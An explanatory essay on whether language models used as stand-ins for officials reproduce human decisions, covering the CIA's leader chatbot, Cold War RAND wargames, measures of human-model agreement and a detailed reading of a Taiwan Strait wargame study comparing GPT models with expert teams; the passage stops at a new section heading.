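# Language Models as Stand-Ins for Officials: Do They Reproduce Human Decisions?

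## What does it mean to let a language model stand in for an official?

A language model stands in for an official when someone uses the model's choices in place of the official's. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and governments now have these models play presidents, security advisers, central bankers and judges, usually to find out, without having to ask them, what such people would do. This use assumes that the model decides roughly as the person would.

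The best-known government example comes from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from January of that year, describes a chatbot that the agency had developed over the previous two years. It answers analysts' questions in the role of foreign presidents and prime ministers. CIA analysts had long profiled leaders by hand, using public material and what spies had collected, and then used the profiles to predict the leaders' behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had built the chatbot. There is no public record of how often its answers have matched what the real leaders went on to do.

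Nover noted in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA did not disclose what technology the chatbot runs on, whether contractors helped, or how it protects the conversations. Later statements concern AI at the agency in general. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the CIA cannot "wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech". There appears to be no published test of the chatbot.

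A second CIA tool shows why such a test would matter. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a chatbot that writes annotated summaries of open-source material for thousands of intelligence analysts. Mulchandani said then that analysts must be able to establish with certainty where information comes from. They can check a summary against the original article, but they have no such source when a virtual president answers a question that nobody ever put to the real one. The only direct check is what the real president does later, if the situation ever arises.

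### Models, personas and games

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers, and a single answer is weak evidence of what the model tends to choose.

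A persona prompt is text that specifies whom the model should play, and it can be as short as a job title or as long as a full biography. The model continues the text from the prompt, but the model itself does not change. How well this works depends on how far the training data contained usable patterns in the way such a person talks and decides. A model may reproduce a minister's phrasing accurately and still pick an option the minister would never have considered.

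Much of the evidence about models in official roles comes from wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions for the parties to a conflict and rules or a referee determine the consequences. The Prussian army used wargames to test tactics in the 1860s and 1870s. During the Cold War, according to the Hoover Institution, a political-military type emerged that focused more on leaders' decisions than on battlefield moves.

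*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is a modern example. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, sorted them into 48 teams, and had each team advise the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which an American carrier group meets a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Over two moves, the teams chose from an action menu, a fixed list of options with 21 entries in all. The researchers then gave the same game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model played a whole team. It received the briefing and the backgrounds of six imagined players, wrote out their discussion, and stated the team's decisions.

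A silicon sample is a set of model answers, produced under many persona prompts, that a researcher treats like answers from a sample of respondents. The simulated teams of Lamparth and colleagues come close to one, since the imagined players' backgrounds came from survey data on the real players. A digital twin is a model given one real person's records, such as speeches, votes and interviews, to predict that person's answers or acts. A silicon sample can reproduce the overall distribution of a group's choices without matching any member of the group, but a digital twin is accurate only if it matches the person it imitates. The CIA's virtual leaders sound like digital twins, though the agency has not said what records it gives them.

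### Why officials are the tempting case

A company that wants to know what shoppers think can ask them, so using a model only saves it money. Officials are harder to ask because there are few of them and they have little time. In April 1956 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, ran a month-long political-military game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reports that the 13 team members, including three senior foreign service officers, gave it practically all their working time. Few institutions could spare that much time often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Military policymakers and their war games*, a 1987 review of Thomas Allen's book on the subject, reported that games took so long that many high-ranking participants sent junior staff instead. The human result of an official wargame may therefore also come from people standing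 in for the officials.

These difficulties remain. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) lists recruitment, bias and generalisability among the problems researchers have to manage. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls wargaming costly and opaque and argues that language models would let many more people take part.

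American policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they delegate that job to an intelligence service, as Martin explains in *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal. Wargames cannot recruit an adversary's leaders either, so somebody else has to play them, and people who can do so are scarce. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, complained of a chronic shortage of specialists who could play the Soviet leadership.

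This scarcity lowers the bar for usefulness, because the realistic alternative to a virtual Kremlin was an American expert's guess, when an expert was free. But it also takes away the means of checking the model's predictions, since a foreign head of state will not fill in a questionnaire afterward, as shoppers can.

### Predicting, advising, deciding

A language model may predict what an official would do, advise an official on what to do, or decide in the official's place. People who discuss AI in government often fail to distinguish these three jobs, which call for different standards. Whether language models reproduce human decisions is a question about prediction.

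A good prediction matches what the person would choose, mistakes included, while good advice is advice that would turn out well if followed. The designers of RAND's 1956 game separated the two. Emery relates that the foreign teams had to act as they judged "their" governments would, which the designers called predicted strategy, while the American team could pursue whatever strategy it thought best. If a president would misread a signal and overreact, an accurate stand-in has to overreact too, but an adviser that did so would be dangerous. A model can therefore be a poor stand-in because it is too sensible, and a close match with human choices is not a reason to let a model give advice.

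Letting a model decide gives it authority, because its choice takes effect without a person making it. A model that plays a general in a wargame does decide, in a sense, but its choices have no effect outside the game. If the organisers want to know what a real general would do, they are still using the model to predict. Letting a model make a real decision is a much larger step, and each use needs its own evidence.

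Real projects combine these jobs. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a trial in which language models applied the rules, assisted human players and ran whole factions by themselves. When models played alone, the story stayed coherent but the procedure broke down badly. Applying the rules is a separate job, because a referee does not imitate anyone. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an AI agent that acted as a referee. Staff officers submitted their planned moves, and the agent returned a ruling of roughly 800 to 1,200 words with estimated losses, positions and fuel stocks. A model that does this well might still be very bad at playing the enemy commander.

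### Computer players before language models

Emery's article centres on a contrast between two RAND games of the 1950s, both played by people. Current papers on language models, however, often say that the US military replaced human players with computers during the Cold War, and that this led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues give this account and cite Emery for it. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) gives a shorter version and also cites Emery.

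RAND's mathematicians built the first game. It reduced the world to nineteen countries with five-commodity economies. A table fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb, and in the standard case the target lost 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of its population. Play led to nuclear war several times. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, after which a player representing a synthetic Middle East occupied them both. RAND's social scientists thought the design absurd and made a rival game with free-form moves, secret communications and a committee that injected unforeseen events. They played it four times in 1955 and 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

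Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, did describe the human player as "something like an analogue computer", which may be how computers got into the story. Emery thinks the games had different results because realism engaged the players' emotions and abstraction suppressed them. That is plausible, but the two games differed in almost every respect, and Emery allows that the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously. Even when all the players are human, the design of a game can apparently determine whether they never use nuclear weapons or use them repeatedly. A comparison of human and model players therefore means little unless both play the same game.

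Serious efforts to replace human wargame players with machines began around 1980. The Pentagon wanted something better than the existing games, which Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, called "slow, expensive, and narrow in scope". A single game also could not show what would have happened with a different person playing the president. RAND's solution was to automate every player. Its first "Red Agent", demonstrated in January 1981, described a crisis along fifteen dimensions, found the nearest situation for which its programmers had prescribed an action, and took that action. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, thought the main attraction of a machine player was that its reasons would be explicit, reproducible and open to argument.

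By 1986 Davis and colleagues were building families of artificial leaders, Soviet "Ivans" and American "Sams", which they already called "stand-ins for human players". Each Ivan began as a short essay on its world view, values and temperament. The analyst then filled in a checklist (willingness to use nuclear weapons, view of the opponent), ranked possible escalations, sketched decision trees, and wrote many if-then rules. Under one rule, a particular Ivan treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

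A persona prompt is very nearly that opening essay without any of the later steps. The language model supplies the rest from what it learned in training. This saves months of work, but it gives up what Levin and Builder prized, a list of rules that a sceptical colonel could read and dispute.

It is hard to establish whether the Ivans and Sams were quicker than people to use nuclear weapons. According to the blurb for Allen's book, reproduced on Fantastic Fiction's *War Games* page, the Pentagon sought a program that would cross the nuclear threshold when human players would not. Kirkus Reviews (1987) took Allen's main worry to be an automatic system that might start a nuclear war when commanders would hold back. A blurb is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the Pentagon asked for a program that would use nuclear weapons, and its doing so is no evidence of how computers play without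 that requirement. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, wanted models that could generate crises ending with or without nuclear use.

An older and broader objection is that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because computers cannot capture the complexity of real crises. Brewer and Blair argued this in 1979, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. Davis and colleagues conceded much of it. They had no true experts to copy, since there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars, and they did not think anyone could validate such a model like a program for solving equations. They proposed looser tests of whether the models usually performed as well as the human control teams in wargames, whether they covered the variables that experienced people thought important, and whether analysts thought more sharply after comparing their own reasoning with the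 models' output. A model could pass all these tests without ever making the same choice as a Soviet leader.

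## What would count as capturing human decisions?

Unlike RAND in the 1980s, researchers who test language models usually compare the models' choices with people's, but they disagree about what has to match. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews such comparisons. Some researchers counted a match when a change in an experiment shifted the model's responses in the same direction as people's. Others wanted the same spread of answers, and others required only that readers could not tell the model's text from a person's. So the claim that a model "captures" human decisions means little unless its author says what matched.

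At least eight different claims about capturing human decisions are in use, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. A treatment effect is the change in decisions caused by changing one feature of a scenario, such as adding a deadline.

| Claim | What has to hold | What else follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible text | Readers find the answer believable, or cannot tell it from a person's | Nothing |
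| Same most common choice | The option most people pick is also the model's most frequent one | Nothing |
| Same distribution of choices | Each option gets the same share from people and model | The same most common choice; if it holds in every version of the scenario, the same size of effect |
| Same direction of treatment effect | A change in the scenario moves people and model the same way | Nothing |
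| Same size of effect | The change moves them by the same amount | The same direction |
| Same differences between kinds of people | Soldiers and diplomats, say, differ as much in the model as in life | Nothing about overall levels or average effects |
| Same choice by a given individual | The model picks what that person picks | If it holds for everyone in every version, the same distributions, effects and group differences |
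| Same reasons or process | The model arrives at the choice as the person does | The same choice, if the model also has the person's information |

Producing plausible text is logically independent of meeting the other criteria. A program that printed only "strike" or "hold" could match every official's decisions without writing any believable prose. Fluent prose is poor evidence of anything else because developers train language models to produce it.

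A model that reasoned exactly like a minister could still choose differently if it lacked a secret cable the minister had read that morning. It could also reach the same choice by a different procedure, so matching choices don't prove that the model reasons as the minister does.

A model can match people's average behaviour without matching how much individuals vary. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people, linked in a network, chose round after round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Of the nine models they tried, a version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average. Cooperation among its simulated players fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But on a grid-shaped network, individual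 cooperation rates varied much less among the simulated players (standard deviation 0.069) than among people (0.170). *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a similar result in business-decision experiments, where models reproduced summary effects but often did not reproduce the distribution of human answers.

### A deadline and a hundred officials

An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. A hundred officials read a crisis briefing and choose either to strike or to hold. The number who strike is 30 if the briefing sets no deadline and 50 if it sets one.

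Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, give a notation for this. Let Y be 1 if a person strikes and 0 if not. The human effect, written τ_H, is the average of Y with the deadline minus the average of Y without it:

τ_H = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The model effect, τ_L, is the same difference computed from a language model's answers. Zhu and colleagues define both effects as averages over individuals. But nobody can observe one individual's fresh reaction to both versions, so experimenters randomly assign each person to one version and compare the groups. *Behavioural correspondence* is agreement between human and model results on one stated quantity, here the effect of the deadline.

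Model A strikes 5 times in 100 without a deadline and 25 times with one. Its τ_L is 0.20, the same as the human figure, although its strike rates are badly wrong. An adviser could use Model A to judge whether setting a deadline is dangerous, but not to estimate the chance of a strike without one, because Model A's rate is 5 per cent and the human rate is 30 per cent.

Model B strikes 30 times both with and without a deadline. That matches the human count when there is no deadline, but the model's deadline effect, τ_L, is zero, so the first adviser would conclude from it that deadlines are harmless.

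Whether two effects are the same size depends on the scale. Model A matches the officials exactly in percentage points but is far off in relative terms, because its strikes rise fivefold while theirs rise by two-thirds. Many psychologists instead divide the effect by the spread of the answers. If a model's answers vary less than people's, this inflates its effect even when its average moves by the right amount. Hullman and colleagues cite several comparisons in which models' answers varied less.

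Language models can get the direction of an effect right and its size very wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. The label shifted ratings in the same direction among people and in all three models. By the paper's measure, it explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, about 0.2 per cent in those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 16.8 per cent in those of a small Llama model. People rated headlines from their own political side about half a point higher, on a ten-point scale, than headlines from the other side. GPT-5.2 came close to that gap, Google's Gemma 2 showed about a third of it, and the Llama model showed none.

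A model can also get the direction of effects right by reacting to every change in a scenario. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where human subjects had shown none. Such a model is a poor guide to which details of a crisis matter, because nearly every detail will appear to matter.

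The Taiwan Strait game of Lamparth and colleagues, played by models from 2023 and 2024, contains near-relatives of Models A and B. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, against 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-3.5 was the only one of the three to react to how well a ship's crew had been trained on a new weapon, a detail that made no significant difference to the human teams. GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with the human teams about which of the three varied details mattered, and missed the human frequency on most actions. (With only 48 human teams, a modest effect of training could have gone unnoticed, so GPT-3.5 may have been less wrong than it looks.)

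### Who answers, and what moves them

τ_L can miss τ_H for two separate reasons, and Zhu and colleagues give each a name. *Sample correspondence* is the resemblance between the personas in the prompts and the people the study is about. *Contextual correspondence* holds when a change in the scenario moves the model as much as it would move a person of the same description.

Suppose that 40 of the hundred officials are soldiers and 60 are diplomats. The deadline raises the strike rate by 35 points among soldiers and by 10 among diplomats, which gives the overall 20 points (0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10). A model might reproduce both reactions perfectly, but if its user prompts it to play 80 soldiers and 20 diplomats, the overall effect will be 30 points (0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10). The error comes from the sample, since the contextual correspondence is perfect. Anyone who knows the true mix of officials can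 correct it by reweighting the two groups.

Another model simulates the right mix of soldiers and diplomats but shows both groups moving by 20 points. Its overall effect is exactly right, even though its effect for each group is wrong. Reweighting the groups won't reveal the error, because the model's overall effect is 20 points for any mix. To find it, researchers need human results for soldiers and diplomats separately, or for a new group of officials with a different mix, where the model's overall effect will be wrong.

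Zhu and colleagues expect contextual correspondence to be the easier of the two because the scenario's text includes the factor that is supposed to influence the model. A persona prompt, by contrast, leaves out most of what makes a person who they are. Their expectation is reasonable for a deadline, which can be stated in one sentence, but less convincing for fear or exhaustion, because a briefing can mention these states without producing them.

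### Why raw agreement rewards uniform answers

Predicting individuals sounds like the most demanding test. Scored as a simple percentage, it is easy to pass for the wrong reasons.

When there is no deadline, Model C strikes 30 times, which is the correct number, but it assigns those strikes to officials at random. The chance that an official and the model both strike is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so Model C agrees with individuals 58 per cent of the time. A model that never strikes agrees with all 70 officials who hold, and so scores 70 per cent, 12 points more than Model C. It does this even though it uses no information about individual officials and could never predict a strike.

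Tuning a model for this kind of accuracy will push it toward giving everyone the majority answer, but accuracy may fall if the developer tunes it to match the distribution instead. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes this tension in models trained on large collections of human responses. The example shows that the training need not be at fault, because a model that cannot tell who will strike becomes less accurate when it varies its answers to match the distribution.

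Chance-corrected agreement removes the reward. The usual measure for two raters, Cohen's kappa, takes the observed agreement *p_o* and the agreement *p_e* to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Kappa is zero for Model C, where observed and expected agreement are both 0.58, and for the model that never strikes, where both are 0.70. A model that struck 30 times and matched 20 of the officials who struck would agree with 80 officials out of 100. Its expected agreement would still be 0.58, so its kappa would be 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

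Kappa works poorly for rare choices, which are often the ones that matter most in a crisis. If only 2 officials in 100 would use a nuclear weapon, a model that never does so matches 98 per cent of their decisions but has a kappa of zero. If the model correctly identifies one of the two and raises no false alarms, that one correct prediction raises kappa to about 0.66.

We also should not expect a perfect score, because people do not agree perfectly even with themselves. Researchers judge a model's agreement against the *human ceiling*, the rate at which people agree with each other or with their own earlier answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured it for 1,052 American adults, who completed a two-hour interview and surveys, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. On the General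 Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, predicted 72.8 per cent of the answers when given a person's interview and survey records. When given only demographic facts, it predicted 60.4 per cent, barely more than the 59.3 per cent from always choosing the sample's most common answer.

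It makes more sense to judge a simulation by how much it improves on a rule that uses no information about the person, such as always guessing the most common answer. Results are often reported instead as a share of the ceiling, which is the accuracy of the person's own retest. The best simulation reaches 92 per cent of that ceiling, but the most common answer already reaches 75 per cent. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a similar standard, which judges a theory by how much of the predictable variation it captures. The most common answer and the retest are about 20 points apart. The simulation with full records covers about two-thirds of that gap, while the demographic one covers about a twentieth. This is a concern for anyone whose persona prompt gives only a job title and a nationality.

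Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, show that a high score can mean little. They compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in new studies, giving partial credit for near misses. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.20.

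The choice of ceiling also matters. Two officials picked at random from the invented hundred would agree about 58 per cent of the time. If that is the ceiling, Model C has reached it and the model that never strikes has exceeded it. Agreement between different officials is a fair ceiling for a model that imitates "an official", but much too low for one that imitates a particular official.

A model can match a person's decisions more often than those decisions match each other. If an official would strike on eight occasions out of ten, two of her decisions will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model that always predicts a strike will be right 80 per cent of the time.

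A model can also agree with most individual officials and still get the treatment effect completely wrong. Suppose it agrees with 90 of the hundred officials in each version. Without the deadline, it wrongly predicts that ten officials who hold will strike, for a total of 40 strikes. With the deadline, it wrongly predicts that ten officials who strike will hold, which again gives 40 strikes, so its τ_L is zero. Hullman and colleagues explain that small errors seriously distort estimates when they vary with the thing being studied. They cite a simulation in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced heavily biased estimates, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

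Uniform answers can also inflate a model's apparent agreement with humans when researchers compare effects. When Zhu and colleagues checked which personal traits altered people's reactions, their model matched the human data in 84.3 per cent of cases, but in all of those cases neither the model nor the human data showed a significant difference.

### From the model to the player, and from the player to the official

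All these measures compare a model with people who took part in a study. A planner who wants to know what an official would do in a real crisis also has to infer that from what the participants did. Lamparth and colleagues' data cannot show whether the experts in their game chose as real advisers would with a real fleet at risk.

A good analytic wargame needs players who act as they would in real life and whose expertise and background mirror those of real decision-makers, according to PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution. The article *Wargaming for International Relations Research* lists ecological validity, or close resemblance to real conditions, among the method's strengths. A reviewer of that article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, accepts that wargames may resemble reality more than survey experiments do. But the reviewer calls it a leap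 to conclude that players think and behave as policymakers would under extreme stress, when cities could be destroyed and millions of people could die.

The reviewer's argument is stronger, at least for decisions about war. Human players behaved in opposite ways in RAND's two games of the 1950s, so at most one of the games can have shown how leaders would act.

The distinction between sample and contextual correspondence also applies to this second step. The players may be the wrong people, such as graduate students or retired officers. Recruiting serving officials solves that problem, but in a seminar room they still won't feel the fear they might feel in a real situation.

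Errors in the two steps can add up or cancel out. Suppose that 30 in 100 players strike, but only 10 in 100 real officials would. A model that strikes in 30 of 100 runs would pass a test against the players but strike three times as often as the officials, while a model that strikes in 10 would fail the test despite matching the officials.

Treatment effects may carry over better than levels in the second step. If real danger made everyone less willing to strike by the same amount, the levels would fall but the deadline would still have a 20-point effect. But danger and deadlines may well interact, because a real deadline can take away an official's last chance to check whether a warning is false, whereas a deadline in a game makes a player somewhat uncomfortable.

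Most studies test only whether a model decides as the study's participants do, with good reason. Real crises are few, nobody can rerun one without its deadline, and the famous ones are in the history books on which developers train their models. A study that uses members of the public relies on the further assumption that officials decide as the public does.

### Is it enough to match the choice?

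Some researchers would be satisfied with a model that passed both steps. On this predictive view, a stand-in exists to forecast choices, and how it arrives at them matters only to its developers. The CIA's human analysts do not think like the foreign presidents they profile, but people don't fault an accurate forecast for that.

The best evidence for the predictive view comes from psychology. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did. When the paper's scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability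 of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

Centaur also predicted people's choices when the material was unfamiliar. Its training data included a game about spaceships in search of treasure, and it predicted choices in other researchers' version of the game, which used magic carpets instead. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than the original Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of its training data. If a model still predicts people's choices after changes like these, it has presumably learned the regularities that matter, however it works internally.

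Supporters of the cognitive view reply that a model can predict behaviour without revealing anything about the mind that produced it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step toward a unified "model of behavior *sans* cognition". They point out that a real theory of memory rules some patterns out. No serious theory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur's method would learn that pattern as readily as the true one if the data contained it. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human strategies with 64 per cent accuracy and those of an artificial agent with only 35 per cent. But that result concerns Centaur as they trained it, and the objection is that the same method could have learned the agent's choices if trained on them.

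*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the Centaur model behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations because it lacks the limits of human minds. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

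Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran the most telling test. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed the instructions, which explained what participants were trying to do. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so when the instructions were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still predicted better on two tasks. Full instructions did improve its predictions, so it made some use of them. But much of its success evidently came from patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or to alternate. A model predicting a president's decisions in a first nuclear crisis would have no earlier choices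 of that kind to use.

For shopping or card games, the predictive view seems right. Researchers can test a model on thousands of decisions like the ones they care about, and a good record is reason enough to use it. Crisis decisions are different because there are few past cases to test a model on. Anyone who relies on a stand-in in a new kind of crisis has to assume that it responds to the same features an official would, which is an assumption about process. In the network experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the model's average cooperation followed a curve that looked human, but its players reacted to their neighbours' last moves by a different rule from the one people used. If the neighbours behaved differently, the model's cooperation could diverge from people's.

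Asking a model for its reasons cannot settle whether it captures human decisions. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' explanations omitted parts of the input that had systematically affected their answers. People's accounts of their own motives are also unreliable, but psychologists have had much longer to study how those accounts go wrong.

Liu and Ding's method is a partial check that does not depend on explanations, and it would be easy to use in a wargame. A researcher can delete the crisis from the briefing, leave the action menu, and run the stand-in again. If it picks the same options as before, the crisis had very little to do with its earlier agreement with the human players.

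## Do models choose as human players do in crisis wargames?

A crisis wargame is one of the few settings where people and models can face the same decision. Both get the same briefing and choose from the same list of actions, and a researcher counts how often people and models pick each one. A team that plays once yields one set of choices, so it takes dozens of teams to estimate how often people would open fire.

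Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams for their Taiwan Strait game. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the study is still worth reading closely because it measured agreement with human players in several ways, and the models' ranking depends on the measure used.

### Forty-eight teams near the Taiwan Strait

The teams played deputy cabinet officials. In the first move, the commander of the carrier group wants permission to use a new AI-enabled defence system. The team picks orders from a list that runs from holding fire at all costs to firing on nearby Chinese vessels. In the second move, the system has opened fire and killed Chinese fishermen, whatever the team ordered. Every team therefore faces the same second crisis, which makes the answers easy to compare but means that no team has to deal with the results of its own orders.

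The researchers randomly varied three details: the weapon's accuracy (70–85 or 95–99 per cent), the crew's training, and China's reaction to the deaths. China's reaction had a significant effect on the choices of the human teams and all three models. The only other significant effect was that of training on GPT-3.5. In one version of China's reaction, Xi Jinping says in a secret speech that the time is ripe for reunification, and China claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan; in the other, the Chinese boats withdraw. The agreement between humans and models is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any reader of the briefing would respond differently to these two versions. The comparison also shows only whether each detail had a significant effect, not whether the effects were similar in size.

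The counts of matching actions (16 of 21 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4, 9 for GPT-4o) need similar care, because a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the human and model frequencies. A simple calculation from 48 human teams and 80 games per model shows that, for an action people choose about half the time, any gap under about 18 percentage points would count as a match. But a perfect stand-in would probably fail to match on one of the 21 actions by chance.

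In the earlier conference version of the study, Lamparth and colleagues had only 107 players in 21 teams, and they counted 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. With so few teams, gaps of up to about 24 points would have counted as matches. More teams make real differences easier to detect, so the number of matches should have fallen in the later version if the small sample had been hiding such differences. It rose instead, which slightly strengthens the case that the models choose as people do.

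I would put less weight on the results for the three details than on the action counts, because some of them changed between versions of the paper. In the conference paper, the weapon's accuracy affected both models and crew training affected neither. In the later version, accuracy affected no model and training affected GPT-3.5. A larger human sample cannot explain these changes, because they concern the models. The direct comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same values in both versions, so the simulated games were apparently the same and the analysis must have changed.

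Those counts treat all actions as equally important, though no president would do so. All three models ordered "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to let the new weapon choose targets while a human controlled the firing. In the second move, every model chose to expand arms production more often than people did. Each model also tended to choose a different additional action: GPT-3.5 called up the civilian reserve, GPT-4 ordered domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o ordered clandestine operations.

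Differences between the models were sometimes very large. GPT-3.5 was 23 percentage points more likely than either of the others to fire at Chinese vessels, and over 50 points more likely to activate the reserve or a draft. Switching models halfway through a project would therefore have changed an analyst's findings.

Lamparth and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the models were more aggressive than people. Simulated teams could escalate more through the new weapon while being more reluctant to shoot first, and the second move showed no clear pattern. Payne, a scholar of strategy whose own nuclear crisis games had only models as players, summarises the study in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) as showing that models are "significantly more aggressive than human participants".

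Their measure of aggressiveness is also broad. It is the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, divided by the total. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, while gathering foreign intelligence and even preserving the status quo count as aggressive. The researchers call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players with one another. That is reasonable, but readers who see "aggressive" in the paper's abstract will probably imagine more violent actions.

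Under the same classification, human teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time. Human teams that had acted to de-escalate turned aggressive 65 per cent of the time, a difference of 29 points. GPT-4 came close, with a difference of 26 points (99 against 73 per cent). The difference was only 13 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o, because they nearly always acted aggressively in the second move, whatever they had done in the first. GPT-3.5 was therefore the worst of the three at reproducing how a team's first choice relates to its second, although it was the best at matching how often people chose each action.

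### Polite debates and interchangeable players

Human teams argued, while the simulated players showed what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Each simulated player typically spoke once, naming a preferred option, giving some reasons and agreeing with the previous speakers. They expressed doubt almost only about the accuracy of the new weapon. Prompting them to discuss until they reached agreement made no difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected later models to improve further.

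The debate appears to influence the models' choices, which changed when the researchers varied its length in steps of about 350 words. Longer discussions made all three models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams and took GPT-4o past them. Longer discussions also increased the number of actions per game, which moved every model away from the human teams. Adjusting the length therefore could not make the simulation human-like overall. The researchers settled on about 1,050 words per move.

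Poor debate matters more for some uses than for others. A planner who wants to know how often teams would fire can ignore it if the frequencies are right. But many professional games have a different purpose. Cohen (2026) writes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-time research project and care more about the process than the outcome. They want to see who objects, which options nobody raises, and what changes people's minds. Simulated players who agree one after another show none of this, even if they choose the right option.

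The persona results are worse. Lamparth and colleagues varied the mix of professions, ages and other traits among the imagined players and found no significant difference in any model's actions. Even when they described everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths", they found no significant difference in either move of the game.

Eighty games could miss a small effect, but replacing six pacifists with six sociopaths should presumably have more than a small effect on whether a team shoots. The personas were close to useless, at least for these models. The 80 games are therefore closer to one team playing 80 times under different conditions, with some randomness in its answers, than to a silicon sample of 80 different teams. The spread in their results cannot show how much the outcome depends on who is on the team.

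The researchers suggest that the personas may have failed because one model was writing lines for six characters at once. A separate model for each player might have kept the characters distinct. Where the models matched people in this study, they matched an average of expert teams, and the researchers found no way to make them match a particular team.

### Students against six models from early 2026

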